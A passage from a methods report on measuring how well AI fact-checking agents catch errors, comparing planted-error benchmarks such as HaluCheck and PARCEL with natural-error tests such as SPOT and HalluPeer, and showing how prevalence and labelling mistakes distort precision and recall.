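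- A 95% interval for precision and for recall, by a method that suits small counts and allows for several claims coming from one answer.
- Recall at a fixed review budget, such as the top 50 claims in every 1,000, with the false alarms a reviewer would have to read along the way.
- How anyone looked for misses: which accepted claims they read, how they chose them, what evidence they used and whether they could see the challenger's verdict. If a model did the looking, its own recall and false-alarm rate belong here too. If nobody looked, the report should leave recall blank.

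## Tests with errors planted on purpose

Researchers often avoid the difficulty of measuring recall by planting the errors themselves. They take a text they believe is correct, make some of its statements false, and count how many of these a checker finds. If they change 170 beats per minute to 175 in a guideline summary, for example, they know where the error is and what the correct figure was. They can therefore compute recall without reading the claims the checker accepted.

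Planting errors also takes less work than labelling thousands of claims. For *To Err Is Human*, researchers took five of their own papers, made three copies of each and put six mistakes into every copy, for a total of 90 errors.

The text has to be correct before errors are planted in it, which is hard to guarantee. The same researchers' checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 published AI papers. If the text already contains errors, the test may count a challenger's correct finding as a false alarm. The researchers avoided this by counting only the planted mistakes when they computed recall.

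### Making errors that resemble real ones

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, argue for planting errors instead of collecting natural ones, which are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and expensive to label. Test builders can also keep generating new items, which makes it less likely that a model has already seen them in training.

The HaluCheck benchmark has about 43,000 pairs of a correct item and an altered one, in English and Chinese. Roughly 27,000 of the pairs are factual passages and answers, and most of the rest are records of AI agents carrying out tasks. To decide what to alter, the researchers first looked at which errors models make unprompted. They split model-written descriptions into single facts, as FActScore does, and found high error rates, particularly for numbers and dates. They then chose three kinds of alteration: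 attaching one thing's attributes to another, changing a number or date, and adding an invented detail.

Three models from different developers wrote the alterations, and an alteration stayed in the benchmark only if all three rated it highly. People then inspected 100 items from each part of the benchmark and judged 98% of the alterations in English text to be valid.

The team tested 14 models on sets in which half the items were altered, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 85% accuracy on passages about real people and things, but most other models scored between 50% and 70%. In a separate trial with five Qwen3 models, web search results generally helped more than reasoning before answering.

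HaluCheck grades its alterations as obvious, moderate or subtle. On average, the models caught 87.5% of the obvious cases, 76.7% of the moderate and 81.6% of the subtle. One likely reason the subtle cases were, surprisingly, easier than the moderate ones is that a passage can contain several alterations. An example graded "subtle", about a popular song, changes a songwriter, two dates, a catalogue number and the length of a chart run, and adds an invented magazine citation. A model gets credit for saying the passage contains an error, so it needs to notice only one of the six. A challenger that reads one claim at a time would have to catch each of them separately.

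These recall figures also look better than they are. Average accuracy was about 65%, so recall near 80% implies that the models judged only about half of the clean passages correctly.

How a test scores doubt matters even more. HaluCheck includes 500 English passages about things that don't exist, and a model may answer "uncertain" for half a mark. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall on these passages was 53.4%, far below the 95.9% of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. But Gemini answered "uncertain" 93.2% of the time, so it must have flagged all the remaining passages to reach that score. Its recall is 100% if "uncertain" counts as a challenge and 6.8% if it doesn't. Qwen3-8B accepted about 3% of the invented passages, but its accuracy on passages about real things was 54%, barely better than guessing, so its high recall may come from a tendency to object. Planted-error tests need error-free items too, because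 a test made up only of errors can't reveal this tendency.

### Contradicted claims and missing ones

A planted error can be a claim that contradicts its source or one that the source doesn't contain, and checkers have more trouble detecting the second kind. The clearest evidence comes from *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026), which introduces a legal benchmark called PARCEL. PARCEL uses the short notes that American lawyers put in brackets after a citation to say what the cited case decided.

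Demir and Canbaz had a model write up to ten accurate notes on each of 85 New York Court of Appeals decisions from 2024 and 2025, using 180 notes from real court briefs as examples of style. This gave 849 supported claims. The model then wrote false versions of these, using the full text of each decision so that the altered claims would keep to the topic and vocabulary of the case. The set has 3,396 claims, of which a quarter are supported, half contradict the decision and a quarter assert something the decision doesn't contain.

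Seven models read each claim with the whole decision and answered "supported", "refuted" or "not found". There was no search step, so a missing passage could not cause a wrong verdict. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for each kind of alteration, averaged over the seven models.

| Alteration | What it does | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| *Contradicted by the decision* | | |
| Scope contradiction | Changes a condition, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | 97% |
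| Logic reversal | Inverts the outcome, such as "affirmed" to "reversed" | 96% |
| Entity swap | Substitutes another name or statute from the same decision | 91% |
| Authority swap | Credits the majority's ruling to a dissent, or the reverse | 86% |
| *Missing from the decision* | | |
| Missing detail | Adds a plausible fact, such as a filing date | 81% |
| Unaddressed argument | Says the court declined to address an argument that never came up | 80% |
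| Phantom citation | Adds a relevant precedent that the decision doesn't cite | 72% |

Across all seven models, 15.4% of the missing claims passed as supported, compared with 4.3% of the contradicted ones. Much of the gap comes from one weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, which accepted 48.8% of the missing claims, while the other six accepted 9.9% on average. Those six still did worse on missing claims than on contradicted ones, of which they accepted 4.3% on average. But the ranking in the table changes without Llama, because the other models did slightly better on missing details than on authority swaps.

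The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, showed almost no gap, accepting 3.7% of the missing claims and 3.4% of the contradicted ones. Demir and Canbaz used this model to extract the example notes from the briefs, and it may also have written the test claims, which could have given it an advantage. But if its result is genuine, better models can largely overcome the difficulty with missing claims.

This difficulty is to be expected. A checker can refute a claim with one conflicting sentence, but to establish that a claim is missing from the source, it has to read the whole source and rule out every sentence that might make the same point in other words. Even then, it has nothing to quote. Requiring challengers to quote their evidence, as Pavlíček and colleagues' system does, therefore works well for contradictions but badly for missing claims. The problem should get worse when a checker sees only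 a few retrieved passages, since a claim that isn't in the top five passages may be in the sixth.

A model can also use its own knowledge to fill in what the source leaves out. Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims that at least six of the seven models got wrong, and found that models often accepted a claim because it was legally correct, even though the decision didn't say it. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision never uses those words and only cites the section of New York's traffic law that makes this an offence, but models that knew the law marked the claim as supported.

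That example also shows a weakness in the benchmark. A lawyer could reasonably call the description accurate, since the cited section is about leaving the scene of an accident. PARCEL treats it as missing because its rule requires the text itself to support the claim. The "unaddressed argument" claims raise a similar doubt, because a court that never mentions an argument has, in a sense, declined to address it. Demir and Canbaz report no human check of the labels, so part of the 15.4% may reflect a strict rule more than poor checking.

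### Precision on real papers, recall on altered ones

*To Err Is Human* uses papers written by people, and the mistakes in them are mostly mathematical, so the results apply only loosely to factual claims from a model. Some of the mistakes are factual, though. One paper said a dataset contained 30 million pairs when it actually contained about 0.3 million, and the checker caught this from memory, without a search tool.

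The checker has two stages. GPT-5 lists possible mistakes, and a second GPT-5 call removes those that look like false alarms. The second stage should raise precision, but it probably lowers recall. Reviewers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes the checker reported in 60 papers, or 83.2%. However, it found only 60.0% of the 90 planted mistakes. It caught 66.7% of those in mathematics, 61.9% in tables and figures, 55.9% in ordinary text and 53.8% in cross-references. With 90 mistakes spread over four types, these differences could easily be due to chance.

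Precision was high in large part because the papers contained many mistakes. The checker found 263 confirmed mistakes in 60 papers, more than four per paper, and raised 53 false alarms, less than one per paper. If the papers had contained a tenth as many mistakes and the checker had raised the same number of false alarms, it would have found about 26 mistakes, and its precision would have been 33%.

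The researchers also drew the 60 papers only from those in which the checker had already reported something potentially serious. Roughly a quarter to a third of all papers met that condition, and they probably contained more mistakes than the rest.

Some of the false alarms came mainly from errors in converting PDFs to text, rather than from the checker's judgement. In one paper, the conversion software dropped a square root sign, and the checker flagged the resulting formula. In another, the software lost the indentation that showed which condition an "else" belonged to. Web pages and scanned guidelines would probably cause similar problems for a challenger, and testing only on clean, typed text could miss them.

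### What a perfect score on twelve errors is worth

Planted errors are easy to make, yet some tests use very few. The diabetes screening system in *DIASENTINEL* checks its own reports with four sets of rules, which compare the risk score, laboratory values, trends and citations with the records behind them. The researchers made three faulty reports and three clean ones for each set. The rules caught all 12 errors and raised no false alarms on the 12 clean reports, which the researchers report as 100% sensitivity and 100% specificity.

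With so few cases, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 22% (0.78¹² is about 5%), and recall could be as low as 78%. Even with perfect recall, a 22% false-alarm rate would give a precision of only 12% if 3% of claims were wrong.

The people who planted these errors also knew which rules would be used to detect them. Each rule was tested on the kind of error it was written to catch, such as an altered laboratory value for the rule that compares laboratory values. This is a sensible way to confirm that code works, but it provides little evidence about errors that no rule covers.

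The same system uses a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, to check whether guideline passages support the report's recommendations. This check, which is closer to a challenger agent, caught 16 of 20 unsupported claims and accepted all 20 supported ones. Its recall was therefore 80%, with an interval from 58% to 92%. Repeating the test three times gave identical verdicts, which shows that the model is consistent but doesn't narrow the interval, because the repeats added no new cases.

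Three of the system's four misses were "uncertain" verdicts, which it counts as passes. The fourth was an unsupported claim that contained some of the same numbers as the guideline passage. Counting "uncertain" verdicts as challenges would have raised recall to 19 out of 20, but might also have caused false alarms if the model was uncertain about any of the supported claims. The researchers say the test doesn't reflect the errors or error rate that the system would meet in a clinic.

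### From planted errors to natural ones

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test error detectors, sort benchmarks into three classes by how the errors got there:

- **Natural** benchmarks collect what models write in the course of an ordinary task, and people label the errors afterwards. RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from retrieved documents, is one of these.
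- **Semi-natural** benchmarks also contain mistakes that a model made by itself, but under conditions that make mistakes likely. The builders of PsiloQA withheld the text a model needed to answer the question. Those of HaluEval-Wild picked real user questions that tend to trip models up.
- **Synthetic** benchmarks contain errors, or misleading evidence, that the builder created. HaluEval does this with generated false answers, and FaithEval with source texts that are inconsistent, counterfactual or don't contain the answer.

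HaluCheck and PARCEL are synthetic by this definition. Belikova and Rykov argue that natural benchmarks come closest to real use but give the builder little control over which errors appear. Semi-natural benchmarks contain too many of the errors their conditions provoke. Synthetic ones may contain traces of how they were made, which a checker could learn to spot instead of the errors.

Belikova and Rykov caution that performance on synthetic data "does not necessarily transfer" to natural failures, but they didn't run the same checkers on all three classes to measure how far scores fall.

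Belikova and Rykov's one experiment tests how to score an error's location, which matters for any comparison between planted and natural errors. The person who plants an error knows exactly which words changed, while people who mark natural errors often disagree about where an error starts and stops. The experiment used 154 English outputs that several people had marked. In 22.3% of the pairs of differing marks, one person's marks fell inside the other's.

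They then treated each person in turn as if they were a checker and scored them against the rest. Exact matching gave an F1 of 0.288 when the reference was the text that most of the others had marked, and 0.071 when it was everything that any of the others had marked.

Belikova and Rykov propose a measure that accepts any mark lying inside the reference, and it rose from 0.410 to 0.750 over the same change. However, marking one character in each error earns a perfect score on this measure while covering about 3% of the text marked in the reference.

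A checker could therefore score worse on natural errors than on planted ones partly because natural errors have less clear boundaries. The scoring rule also affects scores on planted errors. When Qiu and colleagues replaced text overlap with a model's judgement of whether two marks referred to the same error, the average F1 for location in HaluCheck fell from 44.4% to 36.8%.

Qiu's group compared planted and natural errors directly. They ran their 14 models on 400 text items from three existing collections and correlated the scores with those from HaluCheck. The correlation for accuracy was 0.87 in Chinese and 0.95 in English, and for recall it was 0.91 and 0.70. On records of agents at work, the correlation for accuracy was only 0.17, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One of the three text collections was FAVA, whose benchmark Belikova and Rykov class as synthetic. If they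 are right, part of the comparison was between two sets of planted errors.

A high correlation means that models which do well on planted errors also tend to do well on natural ones, which helps in choosing between models. It doesn't show how many natural errors any of them will catch. If every model's recall on natural errors were exactly half its recall on planted ones, the correlation would still be 1. *HalluPeer* (2026) provides some more direct evidence that skill can carry over. Its detector, trained on planted errors, caught all 20 genuine errors in a set of real peer reviews, though with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%.

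### Mix, subtlety and frequency

Whoever builds a planted test chooses the mix of error types, and overall recall depends on that mix. In PARCEL, contradicted claims outnumber missing ones by two to one. If either "refuted" or "not found" counts as a challenge, Llama 3.3 70B has a recall of 81% on this mix. With the same recall on each type of error, its overall recall would be 56% if nine in ten errors were missing claims. We can't tell which figure is closer to its performance in a law office without knowing what errors legal AI systems make.

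Natural errors also come in combinations that test builders seldom reproduce. *OptArgus* (2026), which covers mathematical optimisation models, not factual prose, compares items with one planted mistake to the output of real systems. Many of the real outputs had several overlapping mistakes, and the mix varied greatly between systems. In machine translation, *Fact over Fiction* (2026) cites a 2023 argument by Guerreiro and colleagues that synthetic errors differ fundamentally from those that translation systems make.

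The subtlety of natural errors is harder to imitate than the mix of errors. Whoever plants an error starts from the right answer and changes it. A natural error often comes from a model that didn't have the right answer, and a challenger trained on much the same text may not have it either. Models tend to share mistakes, so planted errors probably make a challenger that relies only on its training look better than it is. This matters less when the challenger is given the source, as in PARCEL, although even then what a model learned in training can override the text.

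Builders also choose how often errors occur, usually at rates far above those in everyday answers. Half of HaluCheck's test items contain errors, as do three-quarters of PARCEL's claims. Pooled across PARCEL's seven models, recall is 92% and the false-alarm rate is 2.2%, so precision on the benchmark is 99%. If only 3% of claims contained errors, the same two rates would give a precision of 56%. A planted test cannot measure how common errors are in real use, so someone has to label a sample of the system's real answers.

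## Tests on errors that models and people made unprompted

In a test on natural errors, people compare ordinary text with its source and mark the errors, ideally without seeing any checker's verdict. The researchers then count how many of those errors a checker finds. Most of the text the people check turns out to be correct, so these tests are expensive and usually small.

### What it costs to find an error nobody planted

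For *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had people label the comments that language models wrote on high-school students' faulty Python programs. The labellers spent roughly 200 person-hours on about 5,000 comments from five models and found 330 invalid ones, or about one for every 36 minutes of work.

Researchers have several ways to collect errors faster, but each changes what the test measures. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) gave models tasks they often get wrong, such as checking every detail of a claim against a passage. GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B made mistakes in about 650 of 900 responses. The mistakes were the models' own, but they were this frequent because of the choice of task. Labelling took 14 annotators 90 hours, or about one error every eight minutes if the 90 hours is the total for the whole group.

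Kamoi and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then among the strongest models, detected these errors with "very low recall" and did much worse than people. Polling several models didn't help, nor did asking the same model repeatedly. Those models are now more than two years old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

Another way is to look where automatic detectors disagree. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected ten models' summaries of short passages and ran five detectors on them. They kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Eleven annotators then marked the words in each summary that the passage didn't support, producing a benchmark of 660 summaries.

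The best detector reached a balanced accuracy of 58%, where guessing gives 50%. The score was low partly because of how Bao's group chose the summaries. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, their average accuracy on it can only be 60% or 40%. But the summaries were also hard for 2024 checkers that weren't used in the selection. GPT-4 Turbo and three versions of a checker called MiniCheck scored only 50% to 58%.

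Later results on *FaithBench* are much better. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini reached 84% with a purpose-built prompting method. GPT-4o reached 79.5% with the same method, up from 56% with a plain prompt in the original test, so much of the gain probably comes from the prompting.

Balanced accuracy doesn't show how the mistakes divide between misses and false alarms. Suppose o3-mini flagged 84% of the summaries that contained an error and 16% of those that didn't. If 3% of all summaries contained an error, 14% of the ones it flagged would contain one. Ordinary summaries should cause fewer false alarms than these disputed ones, but how many fewer is unknown.

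### Errors that authors admitted

Researchers can also rely on authors to confirm their own errors. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a benchmark called SPOT from scientific papers whose authors had publicly acknowledged a mistake. They began with papers that authors had withdrawn and with comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report flaws in published work. More than 27,000 of these reports pointed to a specific place in a paper. They kept only reports on papers from 2024 onwards, which models were less likely to have seen in training, and removed reports that needed outside evidence, which left 273. Only 83 papers, with 91 errors, passed the remaining checks.

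People wrote these papers, and 64 of the 91 errors are faulty equations, faulty proofs or duplicated images. Only 18 are values that differ between the text, tables and figures, which is the type of error closest to a factual claim.

OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. These rates imply that it found about 19 errors and made nearly 300 unwanted reports, or three to four per paper. Four runs of o3 together found 37.8% of the errors, because the runs often found different ones. A reviewer would have had to read the unwanted reports from all four runs to get this higher recall.

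Son's group calculated precision by counting every report that didn't match an error on their list as a false alarm, though for 76 of the 83 papers the list contains just one error. Their case studies persuaded them that models were very unlikely to find real errors outside the list, but this assumption is questionable. When reviewers for *To Err Is Human* read every mistake that its checker reported in 60 AI papers, they confirmed 263 and rated 86 of those, about 1.4 per paper, as more substantive. If SPOT's papers are at all similar, some of the o3 reports counted as false alarms were real errors that nobody had yet acknowledged.

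Differences in both the checkers and the methods of measuring precision help to explain why one checker of scientific papers had a precision of 6% and another 83%. Matching a checker's reports to a list of known errors probably understates its precision, and examining each report by hand avoids this problem.

Newer models find more of the errors on the list. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports a recall of over 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on SPOT's equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science. This result is only loosely comparable with Son's, because the test covered only part of SPOT and its grader accepted mathematically equivalent descriptions of an error. Recall also doesn't measure how many false alarms the model raised.

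### Twenty errors caught, with 252 false alarms

For *HalluPeer*, two experts compared 1,161 reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, with the papers themselves, without seeing any detector's output. They found 20 reviews (1.7%) that misstated the paper, so they read about 58 reviews for each one with an error. People wrote these reviews, but checking a statement against a long document is much the same task whether a person or a model wrote the statement.

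The main detector was Qwen3-32B, an open model trained only on errors planted in reviews for a different conference. The researchers compared it with untrained versions and with other models that received only a prompt.

| Detector | Errors caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 20 | 252 | 7% |
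| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on planted errors | 16 | 264 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 | 3% |

The trained Qwen3-32B had perfect recall, but the test included so few errors that the 95% confidence interval starts at 83% or 84%, depending on the formula. The model may therefore miss as many as one error in six.

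On one reading, what the detector learned from planted errors transferred to natural ones. When half of the reviews contained a planted error, a detector with the same training had a recall of 85% and a precision of 87%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 13%. On the authentic reviews, recall was at least as good, although the false-alarm rate rose to 22%. Precision fell to 7%, mostly because only 1.7% of these reviews contained an error. At that prevalence, precision would have been only about 10% even if recall and the false-alarm rate had stayed the same.

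The untrained Qwen3-32B had already caught 19 of the 20, so training added only one catch to reach the perfect score. Training also removed 85 false alarms, about a quarter of the total.

On the other reading, the output would overwhelm a reviewer, because only about one in 14 of the 272 flagged reviews would contain a misstatement. The detector also judges each review as a whole, so the reader would still have to find the doubtful sentence and check it against the paper. But reading 272 reviews is far less work than reading 1,161, so a conference that badly wanted to catch every such error might accept that workload.

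A separate check gave a similar precision. The researchers ran their trained detector on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews, inspected 200 consecutive cases that it flagged, and validated 11 (5.5%, with an interval from 3% to 10%). Some false alarms occurred because a reviewer had accurately repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper, so the statement was unsupported but the mistake was the paper's.

Claude Opus 4.7 missed three errors but raised only three false alarms, so it gave a reviewer far less to read. Its recall and precision were both 85%, each with an interval from 64% to 95%. Chance could easily explain the three-error gap in recall between Claude and the trained detector, but not the gap between three false alarms and 252.

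The researchers suggest using the trained detector as a first screen and passing its 272 candidates to a person or a stronger model. If the stronger model were Claude and it reached the same verdicts again, the two stages would catch at most the 17 errors Claude caught alone, so the only benefit of the first stage would be less computation.

Claude's result is encouraging for challengers because it combines high recall with few false alarms at a realistic prevalence of errors. But it is based on 20 errors, all from reviews in one field, and it depends on the two experts having found every misstatement.

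### Judges that accept almost everything

Jain and colleagues found the opposite problem, that models objected too rarely. They asked 14 models to judge model-written comments on 366 incorrect Python programs, which students had written for 69 assignments. People had labelled the comments from six of the models that wrote them, and about 7.5% were invalid. An invalid comment might suggest a wrong fix or refer to code that wasn't in the program. The comments are feedback on code rather than factual claims, but they often rest on a factual statement about what the program does.

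Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. For a challenger, that means a false-alarm rate below 4% and recall below 25%. A judge that accepted exactly 96% of valid comments and rejected exactly 25% of invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, less than the 92.5% it would score by approving every comment.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest recall, at 53.5%, but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid comments. At a prevalence of 7.5%, its precision would be about 21%, compared with 34% for the judge at the limits. Gemini would find twice as many errors as the judge, but a reviewer would spend more time per error found.

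Jain's group combined the votes of 14 judges to try to improve on single judges. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments, because most judges approved most things. The group then tried a "minority veto", which rejects a comment if at least four judges object. This rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments, or about 140 of roughly 450, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Precision, the share of rejected comments that were actually invalid, would be about 36%. The group chose four because it gave the most accurate estimate of how often each model's comments were valid, on the same labelled data, so it may not be the best number for catching errors.

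No voting rule could have caught all the errors, because more than a quarter of the invalid comments passed all 14 judges. Even a rule that rejected a comment whenever at least one judge did would have a recall below 75%. It would also reject up to 42% of the valid comments, since only about 58% of them passed all 14 judges, and its precision could be as low as 12%.

The team's other method, a regression, estimates how often a model's comments are valid, but it doesn't catch any more bad ones. It takes the share of comments each judge approves and corrects for how often that judge approves bad comments and rejects valid ones. It estimates these two error rates from human labels for a few models. The regression uses the equation for correcting a judge's estimate of prevalence, but fits it for all models and judges at once.

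The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points for one model. The largest error was 4.8 points with majority voting and 2.8 with the minority veto, after the researchers repaired missing verdicts. With labels for five models, the regression's error on the sixth was 1.2 points. Each test held out one model, so this figure appears to be an average over six models, not a worst case. Without labels, the regression was off by as much as 15.8 points.

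The regression assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it judges, an assumption that failed badly in Fiedler's test. The regression helps someone choose between models, but it doesn't show whether a particular comment is wrong.

How readily language models agree also varies. The untrained open models in the peer-review test flagged around a third of the sound reviews, far more than the results from Jain's judges would suggest. The difference may come from the models, the prompts or the tasks. For instance, Jain's prompt described the comments as a teaching assistant's, which may have encouraged the judges to trust them. A designer therefore has to measure both rates for the challenger and prompt in use.

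### When correct answers are the rare ones

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers on answers to very hard questions, where correct answers are rare. A challenger usually faces the opposite situation, where errors are rare. "Precision" in this study means the share of approved answers that are correct, not the share of challenges that are correct.

The project collects 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and uses "validators" to screen models' attempts before experts read them. Unsolved questions have no known answers to check the validators' verdicts against, so Nie's group tested the validators on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions with known answers. The published rates imply that 65 of the 500 attempted answers, or 13%, were correct.

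Simply asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge whether answers were correct was almost useless. It approved about 445 of the 500 answers, and 13.3% of those were right, barely more than the percentage among all 500.

The most precise validator used Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 together. Each model checked in turn whether the answer fitted the question, whether its facts and logic were sound, and whether it was correct. An answer passed only if both models approved it. Of the 40 answers that passed, 16 were right, giving a precision of 40% (interval 26% to 55%) and a recall of 24.6%. The validator's overall accuracy was 85.4%, lower than the 87% it would have scored by rejecting every answer.

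The same verdicts look quite different when rejections count as challenges. The validator disputed 411 of the 435 wrong answers, a recall of 94%, and 89% of its challenges were right. But it also disputed 49 of the 65 correct answers, a false-alarm rate of 75%. If both rates carried over to text with errors in 3% of claims, fewer than 4% of its challenges would be right. Easier material would surely lower the false-alarm rate, but the validator's high precision in this test is still largely due to how common wrong answers were.

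Stricter checking didn't reliably raise the precision of approvals. When o3 ran each stage three times, about 71 answers passed, of which 22 were right. When it ran each stage five times, about 61 passed, of which 16 were right. The extra strictness removed six correct answers and only four wrong ones, so precision fell from 31% to 26%. That drop is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of improvement. Requiring five o3 verdicts to be unanimous, instead of taking the majority, cut the number of correct answers that passed from 37 to nine and barely changed precision.

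Nie and colleagues give two reasons. First, so few answers are correct that losing a handful does a lot of damage. Second, each extra round of questioning gives a model another chance to reject any answer, whereas raising the threshold on a suspicion score removes the most doubtful answers first. An extra round helps only if wrong answers fail it more often than correct ones do. When a model has the same blind spot in each round, a confident wrong answer passes every time.

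Results on the unsolved questions themselves were worse. Of the 144 questions with an answer that passed, people were able to check 91, and only ten of those had a correct answer, a precision of 11%. The wrong answers often cited references that don't exist, even though one stage of the validator was meant to check facts. Looking up each reference in a library catalogue would catch many such errors without relying on a model's judgment.

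### Which errors get through

Tests on unprompted errors contain too few errors to rank error types reliably by difficulty. SPOT gives some results by type, and they suggest that a type that is hard for one challenger may be fairly easy for another. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures but fewer than 5% of the equation errors.

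Small changes to numbers are an obvious risk, such as 175 in place of 170 in the cardiology audit. One NeurIPS reviewer asked why a paper used a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.7, when it actually used 0.2. A pipeline that extracts only statements could easily miss this error because the wrong number is in a question.

Wrong numbers are not especially hard to recognize once a model knows where to look, though. In one of the peer-review tests with planted errors, researchers gave models a sentence containing an error, along with evidence from the paper, and asked what type of error it was. Untrained models did best on numbers, with F1 scores between 0.55 and 0.73. The models didn't have to find the error themselves, but the result suggests that checkers miss wrong numbers mainly because they don't compare the digits.

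The same models did worst on exaggeration, with F1 scores of 0.04 to 0.15. Three of the 11 validated errors in the NeurIPS sample of real reviews were exaggerations. One reviewer wrote that a paper claimed the best results on all benchmarks, when it claimed them on only three. Another wrote that most rival methods were slower and less accurate, when many were slower but more accurate. The third extended a finding about one family of image generators to generative models in general.

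The detector caught those three, so they can't be used to estimate how often checkers miss such errors. But an overstatement is harder to refute than a wrong name, because most of its words match the source and part of it is true. Splitting an answer into short claims can make an overstatement even harder to refute if it separates a finding from the phrase that limits it.

Tests with planted errors support the idea that near misses are the hardest to catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) plants errors in real scientific papers, and for almost every system, average detection rose as the errors went from subtle to blatant. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests legal citations, and its hardest cases cite the right decision but the wrong place in it. Models caught between 36.5% and 60.6% of these in court opinions. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's recall from 48.5% to 59.8%, but no model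 combined high recall on the hard cases with a low false-alarm rate.

Omitted context is even harder to test because there are no words to mark. Annotators for *FaithBench* marked unsupported words in summaries, and the peer-review test's nine error types don't include omissions, so neither test can measure how often a checker notices that something important is missing.

Suppose a trial found that a drug reduced heart attacks but increased serious bleeding, and an answer reports only the first result. Each claim in the answer is true, so a challenger that checks them one at a time has nothing to dispute. Telling it to look for missing qualifiers, as Pavlíček's group did, may help when a single claim is misleading without its context. But the challenger can notice that the bleeding result is missing only if it starts from the trial report, lists the findings that would matter to a patient,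 and looks for each one in the answer.

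## How reliable the labels are

Precision and recall compare a challenger's verdicts with labels, some of which are wrong. A few wrong labels hardly matter when half the claims are errors, but when only 3% are, there can be almost as many correct claims mislabeled as errors as there are real errors, even if labelers rarely make that mistake.

### What a 2% labelling mistake does

Suppose 1,000 claims include 30 genuine errors. The labellers find all 30, but they also wrongly mark 2% of the 970 correct claims, or about 19, as errors. This brings the total labelled as errors to about 49. A challenger that disputed exactly the 30 genuine errors would have a measured recall of about 61%, because the 19 mislabelled claims would count as misses.

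The table shows what happens to a more ordinary challenger, with a true recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| What the labellers do | Labelled errors | Measured recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything correctly | 30 | 80% | 33% |
| Wrongly mark 2% of correct claims, at random | 49 | 51% | 34% |
| Wrongly mark 2% of correct claims, all of which the challenger also disputes | 49 | 88% | 60% |
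| Overlook half the genuine errors, at random | 15 | 80% | 17% |

Random false errors mostly lower recall. If w is the share of correct claims that labellers wrongly mark, then

measured recall = (πR + (1 − π)wF) / (π + (1 − π)w)

where π is prevalence, R is true recall and F is the false-alarm rate. If 30% of the claims were errors, the same labellers would lower measured recall only from 80% to 77%.

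Overlooked errors mostly lower precision, because a correct challenge to an unlabelled error counts as a false alarm.

Labelling mistakes can also make a challenger look more accurate than it is. The labeller and the challenger may both mistake a surprising but true number for an error, and then a false alarm counts as a hit. If the labellers overlook exactly the six errors that the challenger missed, its measured recall is 100%.

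### How well experts label on their own

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested experts on deep research reports, the long documents that AI agents write after searching the literature. They recruited PhD students who had each published as first author in the field they would be checking. Each student proposed six research questions and chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. The researchers picked around 40 claims in each report that were important and likely to be wrong, and the students labelled them.

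A quarter of the items were micro-golds, which are hidden test claims with known answers. The researchers made most of them by altering real sentences from reports, for example by reversing a cause and its effect or dropping a qualifier. The others were narrow claims that the cited source supported. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

Working alone, the students labelled 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims correctly. Marking every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, because 120 of them were altered. If the score depends only on telling supported claims from unsupported ones, the students caught between 53% of the altered claims (if they got every supported claim right) and 73% (if they got every supported claim wrong).

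This is a poor result for people checking their own subject, but it seems to come from only five experts, since the test set has 15 reports at three per expert. The task was also unusually hard. A single claim could take hours to settle, because the evidence was spread over several papers. Checking a heart-rate threshold against a guideline should be much easier.

### Letting a model dispute the label

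Huang's group concluded that experts might do better at settling disputes than at labelling from scratch. They call their procedure Audit-then-Score:

1. The benchmark stores a label for each claim, with a written reason once the experts start giving them. The first version comes from experts working alone.
2. A model reads the claims and gives its own verdicts.
3. Wherever its verdict differs from the label, the model submits a proposed label with evidence.
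4. An auditor, who may be a person or another model, compares the case for each label and changes the label only if the new evidence is stronger.
5. The accepted changes become a new version of the benchmark, and the researchers score the model against that version.

The researchers call the model in the second step a challenger, although it disputes the benchmark's labels, not another model's claims. The same experts served as auditors for three rounds, each against a stronger model. The experts didn't know how good the models were, and the researchers warned them that both their own labels and the models' verdicts contained mistakes.

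| Round | Model disputing the labels | Correct on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

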